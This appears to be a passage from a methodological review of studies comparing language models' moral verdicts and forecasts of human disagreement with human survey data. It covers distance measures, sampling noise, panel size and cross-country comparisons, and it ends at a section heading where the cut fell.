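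It is hard to tell how close the models' agreement with the majority labels is to the ceiling. Pairs of people agreed on 88.1% of the items. With three raters and two verdicts per item, the ceiling could be as low as 88%, if all the disagreement came from items on which people in general are evenly split, or as high as 99%, if it was spread equally over all items. Comparing the kappas doesn't narrow this range, because they are not on the same scale. They are 0.849 to 0.857 between the models and the majority labels and 0.755 among people, which implies chance agreement of about 22% and 51% respectively.

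People and models differed more in their stated reasons than in their verdicts. In one item, someone who is supposed to pay at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people labeled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model labeled it morally wrong. Across items about excuses, people's most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9% of choices), whereas the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did.

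People also disagreed with one another about reasons, which accounts for much of their mismatch with the models. For everyday wrongs, the researchers measured the overlap between two raters' reasons as the number of reasons both chose divided by the number that either chose. The average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. On the main reason for accepting or rejecting an excuse, two people agreed 63% of the time, while a person and a model agreed 54% of the time. The models agreed with one another more than people did, so the models' shared preferences are easy to see in the totals.

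A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge. If it is, a difference in reasons could affect verdicts on new items. Suppose someone's excuse for not collecting a friend from the station is that they crashed their car while driving drunk. Two raters who agreed on every item in the test could disagree about this one. A rater who asks whether the excuse bears on the duty might accept it, since the trip had become impossible, while one who reacts to the drunk driving would reject it.

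## Whether models know how far people disagree

A model can reflect a divided public in two ways. When researchers ask it the same question many times, its answers may split in roughly the same proportions as people's answers. Or it may give the same answer every time but correctly estimate, when asked, that 40% of people would disagree. Many studies use the variation in a model's answers to draw conclusions about how well it can estimate disagreement, but a model can do badly on one test and well on the other.

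### Total variation distance

Both tests compare two response distributions, one from people and one from a model. The usual measure is the total variation distance. If pₖ is the share of people who choose answer k and qₖ is the model's share for that answer,

distance = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Suppose 60% of people call an act wrong and 40% do not, while a model calls it wrong in 90% of its answers. The distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. With two options, it equals the difference between the human and model shares for either option. In general, it is the fraction of people who would have to change their answer for the distributions to match, so it runs from 0 to 1.

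The measure doesn't account for the order of the options. If everyone rates an act 3 on a scale from −4 to 4, a model that always answers 4 and a model that always answers −4 both get the worst possible distance of 1. The earth mover's distance is the number of scale points that ratings would have to move on average to match people's ratings, so it is 1 for the first model and 7 for the second.

Sampling noise always pushes these distances up, because they cannot be negative and chance differences cannot cancel out. Two panels of n people from the same population, in which a share p would call the act wrong, will differ on average by about

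0.8 × √[2p(1 − p)/n]

Two random panels of 32 people from an evenly split population differ by an average of about 0.10 in the share who give a particular answer. A model that stated the population's exact share would still miss a panel of 32 by about 0.07 on average. Sampling therefore limits how small the measured distance can be expected to get, just as the noise ceiling limits how high a correlation can be expected to get. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of attitudes to affordable housing, allowed for this by repeatedly drawing pairs of samples from the human answers and measuring how far apart they were.

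### How much a model's answers vary

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on moral verdicts in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that supplied the SCRUPLES anecdotes, with 51,776 judgments of whether the author had behaved acceptably, or 32 per dilemma. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove signs of each post's origin, and kept only the 7.2% that the same model never flagged as resembling forum posts. They then asked each of ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 1.

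On average, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. A council that pooled answers from all the models had the smallest difference, 0.22. Where people were split almost evenly, the difference was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council. The forum's readers judged the original posts while the models judged rewritten ones, which probably increases all these differences somewhat. In a check with 100 participants, people who read the rewritten versions mostly gave the same answers to factual questions about the stories, but they might still have reached different moral verdicts.

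In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), models varied even less. Eight models each made the same 14 choices between two patients 60 times. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of responses, while the models departed from their own most common choice in 0.24% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku).

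Besides varying less than people in their answers, the models sometimes favoured different patients. Dickerson and colleagues also tested them on pairs of patients from the study by Boerstler and colleagues. On the uncontroversial pairs, the models chose the same patient as nearly everyone else. On several controversial pairs, most models consistently chose the patient whom most people had not. They gave more weight than people did to expected years of life gained and to working hours after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list. Making such a model's answers more random would bring them closer to the human distribution but would not correct its priorities.

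### Does agreement fall as people disagree more?

Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when consensus is high, and that alignment deteriorates sharply as people disagree more. Some of the increase in distance between model and human judgments follows from how that distance is calculated. Even a model that always gives the majority verdict differs from the human distribution by one minus the share of people who hold that verdict. Its distance is 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45, nine times as large, when 55% agree.

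The dilemmas fall into five groups of almost equal size by consensus level, so we can estimate how simple rules would score. The table uses the midpoint of each group's range as an estimate of its average consensus.

| Consensus level | Always the majority verdict | Always a 50–50 split | Two human panels of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
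| 0.8–0.9 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| All | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models' distance of 0.34 is better than the majority rule's 0.45. Their overall average is the same as the rule's, so they must have done slightly worse than the rule on the other dilemmas. Their error therefore rises less steeply with disagreement than the rule's does, even though the rule never picks the wrong side, so the rise is not evidence that contested dilemmas are harder for models.

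The averages are stronger evidence against the models than the rise is. An average distance of 0.25 is what one would get by calling every dilemma an even split without reading it. Someone who knew only which side had the majority, and always answered 75–25 in its favour, would average about 0.13. The models' repeated answers therefore contain rather little information about how people divide, even compared with crude rules. Sampling noise is not the main reason, since the human panels' distance was only 0.08.

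Part of the problem is that the models sometimes firmly choose the less popular side. At temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, GPT-4o-mini's average distance was 0.34. The majority rule scores 0.25, and each dilemma on which a model picks the minority side adds the gap between the majority and minority shares, which averages 0.5. The extra 0.09 implies that GPT-4o-mini sided with the minority on roughly 18% of the dilemmas, or more if these were mostly dilemmas on which people were closely split. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the distance to 0.25, because mixed answers reduce the penalty for favoring the minority side.

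The same arithmetic affects the remedy Russo and colleagues propose. Ten values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of those models mentioned when explaining their verdicts, while people's ten most common values made up only 35.2% of theirs. The researchers therefore had a model judge each dilemma many times, each time with a different set of priorities drawn from the values people had mentioned on that topic. The average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and on the most divided dilemmas it fell from 0.31 to 0.05.

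A distance of 0.05 is half the distance expected between two human panels, and lower than the 0.07 expected from 32 independent answers with exactly the right probabilities. But a constant 50–50 answer gets the same score on those dilemmas. Varying the priorities makes a model's verdicts more mixed, and mixed verdicts score well on divided items whether or not the model can identify which items are divided. On 300 new dilemmas the distance was 0.11, slightly better than the 75–25 rule's 0.13. The method may well capture something real about people's reasons, but showing this would require a comparison with a rule that hedges by a fixed amount.

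### One model is not a population

One objection to comparing a model's repeated answers with the answers of many people is that asking a model the same question 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people. We would not expect one person's answers to reproduce a population's disagreements.

The models seem roughly as consistent as a steady individual. Boerstler and colleagues' participants departed from their own usual choice about 12% to 14% of the time on controversial pairs of patients and at most 1% of the time on uncontroversial ones. The models' rates of 0.24% to 6.19% come from a mixture of easy and harder choices. The models also disagree with one another, as individuals do. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 almost never changed their verdict on a scenario when asked again. On a scale where 0 means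 all of a model's answers are the same and 1 means they are spread evenly over the options, they scored 0.043 and 0.055, and DeepSeek scored 0.157. Yet any two of the four models tested agreed on only 63% to 77% of the scenarios. Pooling several models therefore adds some of the variety that a single model lacks, as the council's better score suggests.

Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are not treating a model as a population. They are asking whether a deployed system's answers match the distribution of human judgments, which they consider the relevant comparison wherever people repeatedly query a single system. The reply has some force, because a chatbot that gives a million people the same firm answer to a disputed question can influence opinion in a way that no individual adviser could.

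It is less clear that the system's answers should vary as people's do. If 17% of people would give a kidney to the less popular patient, hardly anyone would want an allocation system to do so at random in 17% of cases. Most people would presumably prefer it to treat like cases alike and tell its users that people disagree about the choice. To do the latter, the system needs an accurate estimate of how many people would choose each option, and the variation in its own answers is poor evidence of whether it has one.

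A system could also decline to choose. Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin to decide which of two patients gets a kidney. People used it in many kinds of scenarios, but models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. Four smaller models began choosing the coin flip after the researchers trained them on 3,960 human decisions. But more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they didn't flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

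The researchers take this as a sign that the models had not learned when to be undecided. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models' input described the patients but not the person choosing. Suppose 30% of people would flip a coin over a pair of patients, and a model does so in exactly 30% of its answers. Since it has no information about which people those are, 70% of its flips will be for people who made a choice, and it will miss 70% of the people who flipped. The right test is whether the model flips more often on the pairs where more people do.

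### Asking for the distribution

Dillion and colleagues compared repeated answers with direct questions about how people would respond, using the 144 scenarios and four models described earlier. For the repeated answers, each model rated each scenario 500 times. In one direct method, stated proportions, the model estimated the probability that participants would choose each of the nine points on the scale. In the other, it estimated the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings, which the researchers used to build a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. They also averaged the distributions from the two direct methods. The table gives the total variation distance from the human ratings.

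| Model | Repeated answers | Stated proportions | Stated mean and standard deviation | Average of the two direct methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Direct questions halved GPT-5's distance from the human ratings. Sampling noise accounts for part of the remaining distance. With about 90 raters per scenario and a typical spread of ratings over nine options, even the exact population distribution would be about 0.10 from the human ratings.

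Weaker models had trouble with the proportions. Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Measured by earth mover's distance, stated proportions were worse than repeated answers for both Qwen (1.92 versus 1.16 scale points) and GPT-3.5 (1.61 versus 1.43). Asking for a mean and a standard deviation was more reliable for both models.

The comparison slightly disadvantages repeated sampling, because that prompt asked for the model's own rating while the others asked for a forecast of people's ratings. A second dataset removes this difference. It has 36 questions about family and gender roles from an international survey of some 45,000 people in 32 countries, and the repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. GPT-4.1's repeated answers were still at a distance of 0.52 from the global distribution, compared with 0.13 for the proportions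 it stated. For Llama 3.3 70B, the distances were 0.55 and 0.24. Persona prompting, which gives the model a different participant's demographic details each time, produced a distance of 0.37 for Llama. With so many respondents, sampling noise is negligible. The survey data appeared after both models' training had ended, but this was the fifth survey in its series, so the models may have learned from published results of earlier rounds.

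People are not especially good at this task either. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), people's estimates of how various demographic groups had answered were off by 0.250 on average, and GPT-4's were off by 0.204. The paper cautions against being much reassured by this comparison, since people are known to misjudge what the other political party thinks.

Dillion and colleagues also tested whether models can tell which scenarios divide people most. GPT-5's predicted standard deviations of people's ratings correlated at 0.53 with the actual ones, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for GPT-3.5. The actual standard deviations are themselves estimates, but with about 90 raters per scenario, perfect predictions would still be expected to correlate with them at about 0.9, so noise explains little of the shortfall. GPT-5 also exaggerated the differences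 between scenarios. When it predicted a standard deviation one point larger, the actual one was only 0.28 points larger on average.

### Training and reasoning

The training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot may cause some of a model's difficulty with questions that divide people. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine dilemmas about whom a vehicle should spare. A perfect forecast of the distribution of human answers scores 100, and a forecast that people split evenly among the options scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below zero.

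Training models to follow instructions improved their forecasts on questions where people largely agreed and worsened them where people were divided. This is better evidence for the main claim than a rising distance, because it compares two versions of a model on the same questions. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that instruction training helps a model understand what it is being asked for, but also concentrates its forecasts on fewer options, which makes them worse when people's answers are spread over many.

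*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models predict disagreement better when they first think through different points of view. The tests covered hate speech, emotions in online comments and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chatbots, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, with reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Asking a model to state the proportions again worked better than counting its repeated answers, coming closer to the human shares in 92.5% of 120 matched comparisons. Repeated answers were better only for predicting the majority label.

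Step-by-step reasoning helped the ordinary chatbots predict how human raters' answers would split. On items with strong disagreement, the reasoning models predicted the split more accurately than the chatbots in only 18% of comparisons, and making them reason for longer did not reliably help. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples on which the two types of model differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the labelling guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the chatbot's output took raters' different backgrounds into account.

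The way the researchers chose the items may exaggerate the harm. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models came closer to the human shares in 62% of comparisons. For the set with strong disagreement, the researchers chose items on which at least two raters had dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half of the panel. Many panels had only about five raters. If 80% of a population would choose a label, a panel of five will split 3–2 about a quarter of the time, so some of the selected items are ones on which people mostly agree. On these items, a model that correctly predicts 80–20 scores worse than one that always predicts a near-even split. More confident forecasts would therefore be enough to produce both the reasoning models' small advantage on ordinary items and their large disadvantage on items selected for disagreement. Neither result comes from moral verdicts,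 and the reasoning models date from early 2025.

### Predicting disagreement from extreme verdicts

GPT-5's correlation of 0.53 suggests that it knows something about which scenarios divide people. It may, however, know only how extreme the average verdict is. On a scale with a lowest point a and a highest point b, ratings with mean m cannot have a standard deviation above

√[(m − a)(b − m)]

On the scale from −4 to 4, the largest possible standard deviation is 4 when the mean rating is 0, 2.65 when the mean is 3, and 1.25 when the mean is 3.8.

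The spread of ratings starts to shrink well before the mean rating reaches the end of the scale, because people whose opinions lie beyond the end all have to give the same rating. Suppose people's opinions of an ordinary act and of a heroic act both have a standard deviation of 1.5, but half of them would rate the heroic act above 4, the highest rating allowed. If they give it a 4 instead, its mean rating is about 3.4 and the standard deviation of its ratings is about 0.9, although people's opinions of it differ as much as their opinions of the ordinary act.

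A model could therefore predict disagreement with a simple rule, that ratings vary less for extreme acts than for middling ones. Suppose the extremity of the mean rating correlates at −0.6 with the actual standard deviations and at −0.9 with the predicted ones. The predicted and actual values would then correlate at 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, even if the model had no other information about disagreement. GPT-5's confidence in its own ratings fits this explanation. It correlated at −0.44 with the human standard deviations, so asking how confident the model was, without mentioning other people's opinions, predicted human disagreement almost as well as asking for the spread.

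For yes-or-no items, the average determines the variance. If 70% of people say "wrong", the variance is always 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Ni and colleagues use the correlation between predicted and actual variance as one of their measures. On their binary labels, it tests only whether a model can tell how far the share who say "wrong" is from one half, which is useful to know but isn't a separate ability from predicting the average.

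Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained small models to predict the variance of ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic comments from the text. The best correlations between predicted and actual variance were 0.39, 0.45 and 0.31, respectively. A baseline model trained only to predict the share of raters who would choose the upper part of the scale reached 0.34, 0.44 and 0.29. These results hint that extremity, or how lopsided the verdict was, could explain nearly all of the predictable variance in these ratings.

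The good fit of GPT-5's stated distributions has a similar explanation. Suppose a scenario's ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.35, which is typical of the human ratings. A model that always gives the most common rating would be at a distance of about 0.70 from the human distribution, while one that states a curve of the right width but centres it a point too high would be at a distance of only about 0.30. GPT-5's own ratings were off by roughly a point on average (the mean squared error was 1.00). If its forecasts of the human mean were about as accurate, it would have come close to its actual distance of 0.27 to 0.30 by stating the same typical spread for every scenario. It would have to account for the fact that people differ, which its repeated answers do not reflect, but it would not have to identify which scenarios they differ about.

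### A control for extremity

Dillion and colleagues report no test that separates these possibilities, but their data would allow one. The simplest is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related once a third is held constant. With s for the actual standard deviations, ŝ for the predicted ones and e for the extremity of the human mean,

partial r = [r(s, ŝ) − r(s, e) × r(ŝ, e)] / √{[1 − r(s, e)²] × [1 − r(ŝ, e)²]}

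In the example above, this value is zero. If it stayed well above zero for GPT-5, the model would have information about disagreement that can't be inferred from the average verdict.

Three changes would make the test fairer. The relation between mean and spread is curved, so it is better to fit a curve to some of the scenarios, use it to predict the spread of the others, and check whether the model's forecasts improve on those predictions. The mean should come from one half of the raters and the standard deviation from the other half, because a stray rating near the end of the scale changes both. The test should also hold constant how confusing people found each scenario. Across all the scenarios, including the reworded ones from Schröder and colleagues, confusion correlated at 0.38 with the spread of ratings. GPT-5 is good at predicting confusion, so it could predict some of the spread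 by spotting badly written scenarios, without knowing what people disagree about.

For stated distributions, the equivalent control is a simple forecast that uses only the average verdict. *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of how well models replicate a survey on promotional offers, compares models with three forecasts made from the human data: an even spread over all the options, the overall distribution for every question, and a single spike at each question's mean. The spike is too easy to beat if people disagree even slightly. A bell curve around each mean, with the same width for every item, would be a much harder test.

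The most direct test would use pairs of items with the same mean rating but different spreads. In the invented table at the start, telling a white lie and eating meat both have a mean rating of 4.0, but their standard deviations are 0.7 and 2.3. A model that infers disagreement only from how extreme the mean is would pick the more divisive item in such pairs about half the time. Each item needs a large panel of raters, since a standard deviation from 90 raters is typically off by about 0.1. The raters also need to answer on a graded scale rather than yes or no.

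Such pairs could also test whether a model can tell two opposed camps from a broad scatter of opinion. Zhang and Çöltekin measure this with an opposition index,

index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

where the three shares are those of raters who choose the low, high and middle parts of the scale. It is 1 when half the raters are at each end and 0 when one end is empty. If only the midpoint counts as the middle, eating meat scores 0.80 and the white lie 0.16. Their trained models found items with a high index harder to predict than others and often underestimated how opposed the raters were.

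## Whose judgments models match

Suppose half of a group rates an act +3 on a scale from −4 to 4, and the other half rates it −3. A model that answers 0 matches the average exactly but agrees with nobody, while a model that answers +3 misses the average by three points but agrees with half of the people.

Correlations over many items can hide the same problem. Suppose the two groups' means lie equally far above and below the overall average on each item. Suppose also that these differences have the same variance across items as the averages and are uncorrelated with them. A model that reproduced the overall averages perfectly would then have a correlation of only √½, or about 0.71, with each group's means. Researchers therefore have to compare a model with each group separately to find out whose judgments it matches.

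### How unequal panels create false bias

A model can seem to match one group's judgments better than another's only because the study recruited more members of that group. Suppose a model's ratings have a correlation of 0.90 with the population mean ratings in each of two groups, and a single person's ratings have a reliability of 0.30 in both. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of each group's mean ratings.

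| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Raters per item | 50 | 5 |
| Model's correlation with the population means | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reliability of the mean | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Expected correlation with the mean ratings | 0.88 | 0.74 |

A researcher who saw only the last row might report that the model is biased against the smaller group. Dividing each correlation by that group's ceiling recovers the 0.90 for both groups. The researcher could also draw five raters at random from the larger group, which would lower its expected correlation to 0.74 as well. The ceiling is hard to estimate precisely from five raters per item, so the corrected figure for a small group needs a wide margin of error.

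Equal panels do not solve the problem if people agree more within some groups than within others. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of how offensive online comments were from 4,309 people in 21 countries, with at least three raters per comment from each of eight world regions. Reliability within regions ranged from 0.09 in the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) to 0.14 in North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. If these figures approximate the reliability of a single rating, a model that perfectly predicted each region's views would correlate with the average of three raters at about 0.48 in the Sinosphere and 0.57 in North America.

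### Age and income in the United States

Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, concluded that models align most closely with younger and wealthier adults. They compared 11 models with 100 American raters on 400 rules of thumb, such as "It is good to be patient". For each rule, the models and 50 of the raters estimated what share of people would agree with it, choosing from five options that ran from under 1% to over 90%. The researchers numbered the options 0 to 4 and measured the distance between a model's answer and the most common answer in a group of raters, averaged over all the rules. When options tied for most common, they used the average of those options.

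For each characteristic, the table shows which group was closest to the most models, and how many raters were in that group and in the largest group.

| Characteristic | Closest group | Models | Raters in it | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–29 | 9 of 11 | 26 | 30–39 (38 raters) |
| Income | $75,000–100,000 | 8 of 11 | 15 | Under $30,000 and $50,000–75,000 (24 each) |
| Marital status | Never married | 11 of 11 | 56 | The same |
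| Children | None | 11 of 11 | 64 | The same |
| Education | Bachelor's degree | 9 of 11 | 62 | The same |
| Gender | Women | 6 of 11 | 56 | The same |

On four of the six characteristics, the closest group is also the largest, as we would expect if differences in panel size created false bias. Galarnyk and colleagues do not correct for panel size. Only 11 raters were aged 50 to 69, and about five or six of them judged each rule, compared with about 19 people in their thirties. Suppose 60% of each age group would choose one option and 40% the next one up, and a model always gives the more common answer. The model's average distance from the panel would be 0.32 with five raters and 0.19 with 19.

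Panel size does not explain the results for age and income, because the closest groups there were not the largest. The income results don't follow a simple pattern: eight of the 11 models were closest to people earning $75,000–100,000, three were closest to people earning under $30,000, and none was closest to people earning over $100,000. The agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 11 were compared with the same 15 people in the $75,000–100,000 band. If those people were unusual for their income, every comparison would share the error.

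Raters were guessing how many people agree with a rule, so the study measures whose estimates of public opinion the models match, rather than whose moral views. The raters' answers agreed with one another no more than chance would produce (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.032). A group's distance from a model may therefore depend largely on which option its members tend to choose regardless of the rule.

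### Early comparisons between countries

International surveys have much larger panels. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, used World Values Survey data from 55 countries. The survey asks how justifiable 19 behaviours are, including divorce, suicide and stealing property. For each country and behaviour, they measured how much more probability a model assigned to a sentence such as "In [country] getting a divorce is always justifiable" than to the same sentence ending in "never justifiable". They averaged the result over five such pairs of endings.

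GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.41 with the countries' mean ratings. When the prompt named no country, scores from the same 2020 model correlated at 0.85 with English speakers' ratings of a different set of items. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the items the English speakers rated were mostly clear cases, such as killing people. Comparing countries on the survey's own items is more informative, and on those items the models matched rich Western countries better than others.

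Ramezani and Xu checked this result by drawing equal numbers of countries from each group. This does not equalise the number of respondents, but sampling noise is not a serious concern here. They also used a Pew Research Center survey in which about 100 people per country rated eight behaviours. On a scale from −1 to 1, the sampling error of an average over 100 people has a variance of at most 0.01, while the country averages for the same behaviour had a typical variance of 0.138, so the noise ceiling is at least 0.96. The World Values Survey has far more respondents, including more than 2,000 each in China and the United States.

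If people outside the West condemn nearly everything on the list, their mean ratings would fall in a narrow range, which could still have lowered the correlations there, as it does for contested items. The direction of GPT-3's errors is better evidence of bias than the lower correlations are. Relative to its other scores, GPT-3 rated political violence and wife-beating as too acceptable in countries outside the rich West, and homosexuality and divorce as too unacceptable in rich Western countries.

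Training GPT-2, an even older model, on survey answers for 80% of the combinations of country and behaviour raised its correlation with the answers for the remaining combinations from 0.27 to 0.83. On behaviours absent from training, the correlation rose only from 0.29 to 0.51. Training on the 80% also lowered the model's correlation with the English speakers' ratings from 0.80 to 0.71.

### Do models understate disagreement between countries?

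In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) used the same two surveys to test whether models' moral scores vary between countries as much as people's answers do. For a typical behaviour in the World Values Survey, the country averages had a variance of 0.075, while the scores of five models had variances of 0.004 to 0.021. In the Pew survey, the variance was 0.138 for the country averages and 0.006 to 0.032 for the models. The researchers conclude that models understate disagreement between countries.

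Sampling noise inflates the variance of survey averages, and the researchers did not subtract it, but it contributes at most 0.01 of the 0.138, as calculated above. Two other features of the method matter more. The model scores are differences between log probabilities, which share no natural unit with survey answers, and doubling every score would quadruple their variance. The researchers also counted "don't know" and missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1 for "never justifiable". If 10% of a country's people do not answer and the rest average 5, the recorded average is 4.5. Countries with different rates of non-response will therefore seem to differ more in their morals than they do.

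A correlation avoids the problem of units. Across the 19 behaviours, the variances of the models' scores correlated with the real variances at −0.20 to −0.04, so the models' scores did not indicate which behaviours divide countries most. But Ramezani and Xu had found a correlation of 0.73 on the same survey for GPT-2 Medium, which scored −0.20 here. They used standard deviations instead of variances, but that should not reverse the sign. The prompt is a more likely cause, because the later study averaged scores from the original wording with scores from "People in [country] believe …", which Ramezani and Xu had found to work much worse. All five models were small, with at most 774 million parameters, so the result may not apply to current ones.

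Newer models match country averages better, at least when researchers ask them for ratings directly. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o's ratings correlated with country averages at 0.50 on the World Values Survey and 0.62 on the Pew survey. Llama 3.3 70B's correlations were about zero on both. However, the researchers asked the OpenAI models for numerical ratings but scored the other models, including Llama, by the probabilities they gave to sentences. This method probably explains much of Llama's poor result, since the same model did far better on another survey when researchers asked it for each country's average.

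### What the 32-country correlation contains

Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B to predict the average answer in each of 32 countries to each of 36 questions from the previous section's survey on family and gender roles. GPT-4.1's predictions correlated with the actual averages at 0.60 and Llama's at 0.50. The survey's target is at least 1,000 respondents per country, so the averages contain very little noise and need no correction for panel size.

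A model can achieve part of this correlation without any information about the countries, because some questions draw higher answers everywhere. The published correlations, regression slopes and errors imply that the country averages had a variance of about 0.41. About 0.23 of this came from differences between questions in their worldwide average, and the other 0.18 came from differences between countries on the same question. If GPT-4.1 had given its worldwide prediction for every country, its correlation would have been about 0.68 × √(0.23/0.41), or 0.51.

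| | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with worldwide averages | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Correlation with country averages, using the worldwide prediction (estimated) | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Correlation with country averages, using the country prediction | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Squared error, using the worldwide prediction (estimated) | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Squared error, using the country prediction | 0.43 | 0.34 |

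Tailoring the predictions to each country raised both models' correlations by about 0.1, so the models captured some of the differences between countries. But most of the 0.60 correlation comes from predicting how answers vary between questions. Tailoring did not reduce GPT-4.1's squared error, because the model exaggerated the differences between countries. When it predicted an average one point higher, the actual average was only about half a point higher.

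### Are rich countries easier to predict?

The largest recent comparison, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026), tested nine open models on 160 World Values Survey questions in 59 countries. It divided people by country and two other characteristics, such as age and gender, and compared the distribution of each subgroup's answers with the one a model predicted. Most models were more accurate for countries with higher incomes, more internet use and better-rated governments.

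Subgroups could have as few as 11 respondents, and the study does not correct for their size. With four answer options, a perfect prediction would fall about 0.05 short of full accuracy when compared with the answers of 11 people, but only 0.005 short with 110. For comparison, the accuracy of GLM-4-9B, the best model, had a standard deviation of about 0.036 between countries. Most subgroups must have been much larger than the minimum, because each country's sample was divided in six ways into only about 41 subgroups in total. Sampling noise in small subgroups therefore probably explains little of the pattern.

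Jian and colleagues also report that GLM-4-9B's answers for Iraq were closer to real American answers than to real Iraqi ones on more than half of the questions. For example, over 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans said they trust their family completely, while the model predicted about 40% for both. This may be hedging rather than an American bias, since a prediction spread over several options will always be closer to the country whose people are more divided. Hedging cannot explain Qwen2.5-72B's answer for Jordan. Asked to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security and 70% of Americans chose freedom. When prompted in English to answer as a Jordanian, the model put all of its probability on freedom, but with an Arabic prompt it put 79% on security.

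US values also persist in Chinese models, according to *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025). The study gave Chinese and American models a moral questionnaire in Chinese and English, and compared their answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. The two samples were large and nearly equal, so panel size could not have produced this result.

The survey of family values fits the pattern less well. GPT-4.1's predictions were good for the United States, Italy and Sweden, but worst for Denmark, Taiwan, France, Greece and Japan, most of which are rich. Llama's were best for India and South Africa. The survey is a narrow test, with 36 questions on one subject, but it shows that a model's accuracy in a country depends on the model and the topic as well as the country's wealth.

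### Why demographic groups are a poor stand-in for moral outlooks

The act that half of all people rate +3 and half rate −3 would have an average rating of 0 among both men and women if each group were evenly split. In a comparison by gender, a model that answers 0 would then appear to match both groups perfectly, even though nobody rated the act 0.

People in real groups also disagree with each other. Dillion and colleagues had Llama answer the 36 questions as each of 16,000 actual participants, 500 from each country. The prompt gave the person's sex, age, country, education, employment and religion, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The correlation between Llama's answers and the participants' own was 0.28. The published figures imply that individual answers had a variance of about 1.56, compared with 0.41 for the country averages. Differences between countries therefore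 account for about 14% of the variation in people's answers to any one question, and differences between people in the same country account for the other 86%.

This limits how well nationality can predict a person's answers. Using each country's exact average on each question as the prediction for everyone there would give a correlation with individual answers of only about √(0.41/1.56), or 0.51. Using the worldwide average for each question would give 0.38, which is higher than Llama achieved with seven facts about each person.

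Most of those facts seem to have helped Llama very little. If it had given everyone its own estimate of their country's average, its correlation with individual answers would have been about 0.26. Answering as particular people raised this only to 0.28. Those answers were whole numbers, which adds some error, so the real benefit may be slightly larger. A better model might use the same details more effectively, but it could not predict differences between people whose details are identical.

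Disagreement within a country can also distort comparisons between countries. India and South Africa were among the countries whose average answers Llama predicted best, but among those it predicted worst when it answered as individual people. One likely reason is that people there disagree more with one another. Even a perfect prediction of a country's average, when scored against individual answers, has a mean squared error equal to the variance of those answers, so ranking countries by individual error partly ranks them by how divided they are.

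### Grouping people by how they judge

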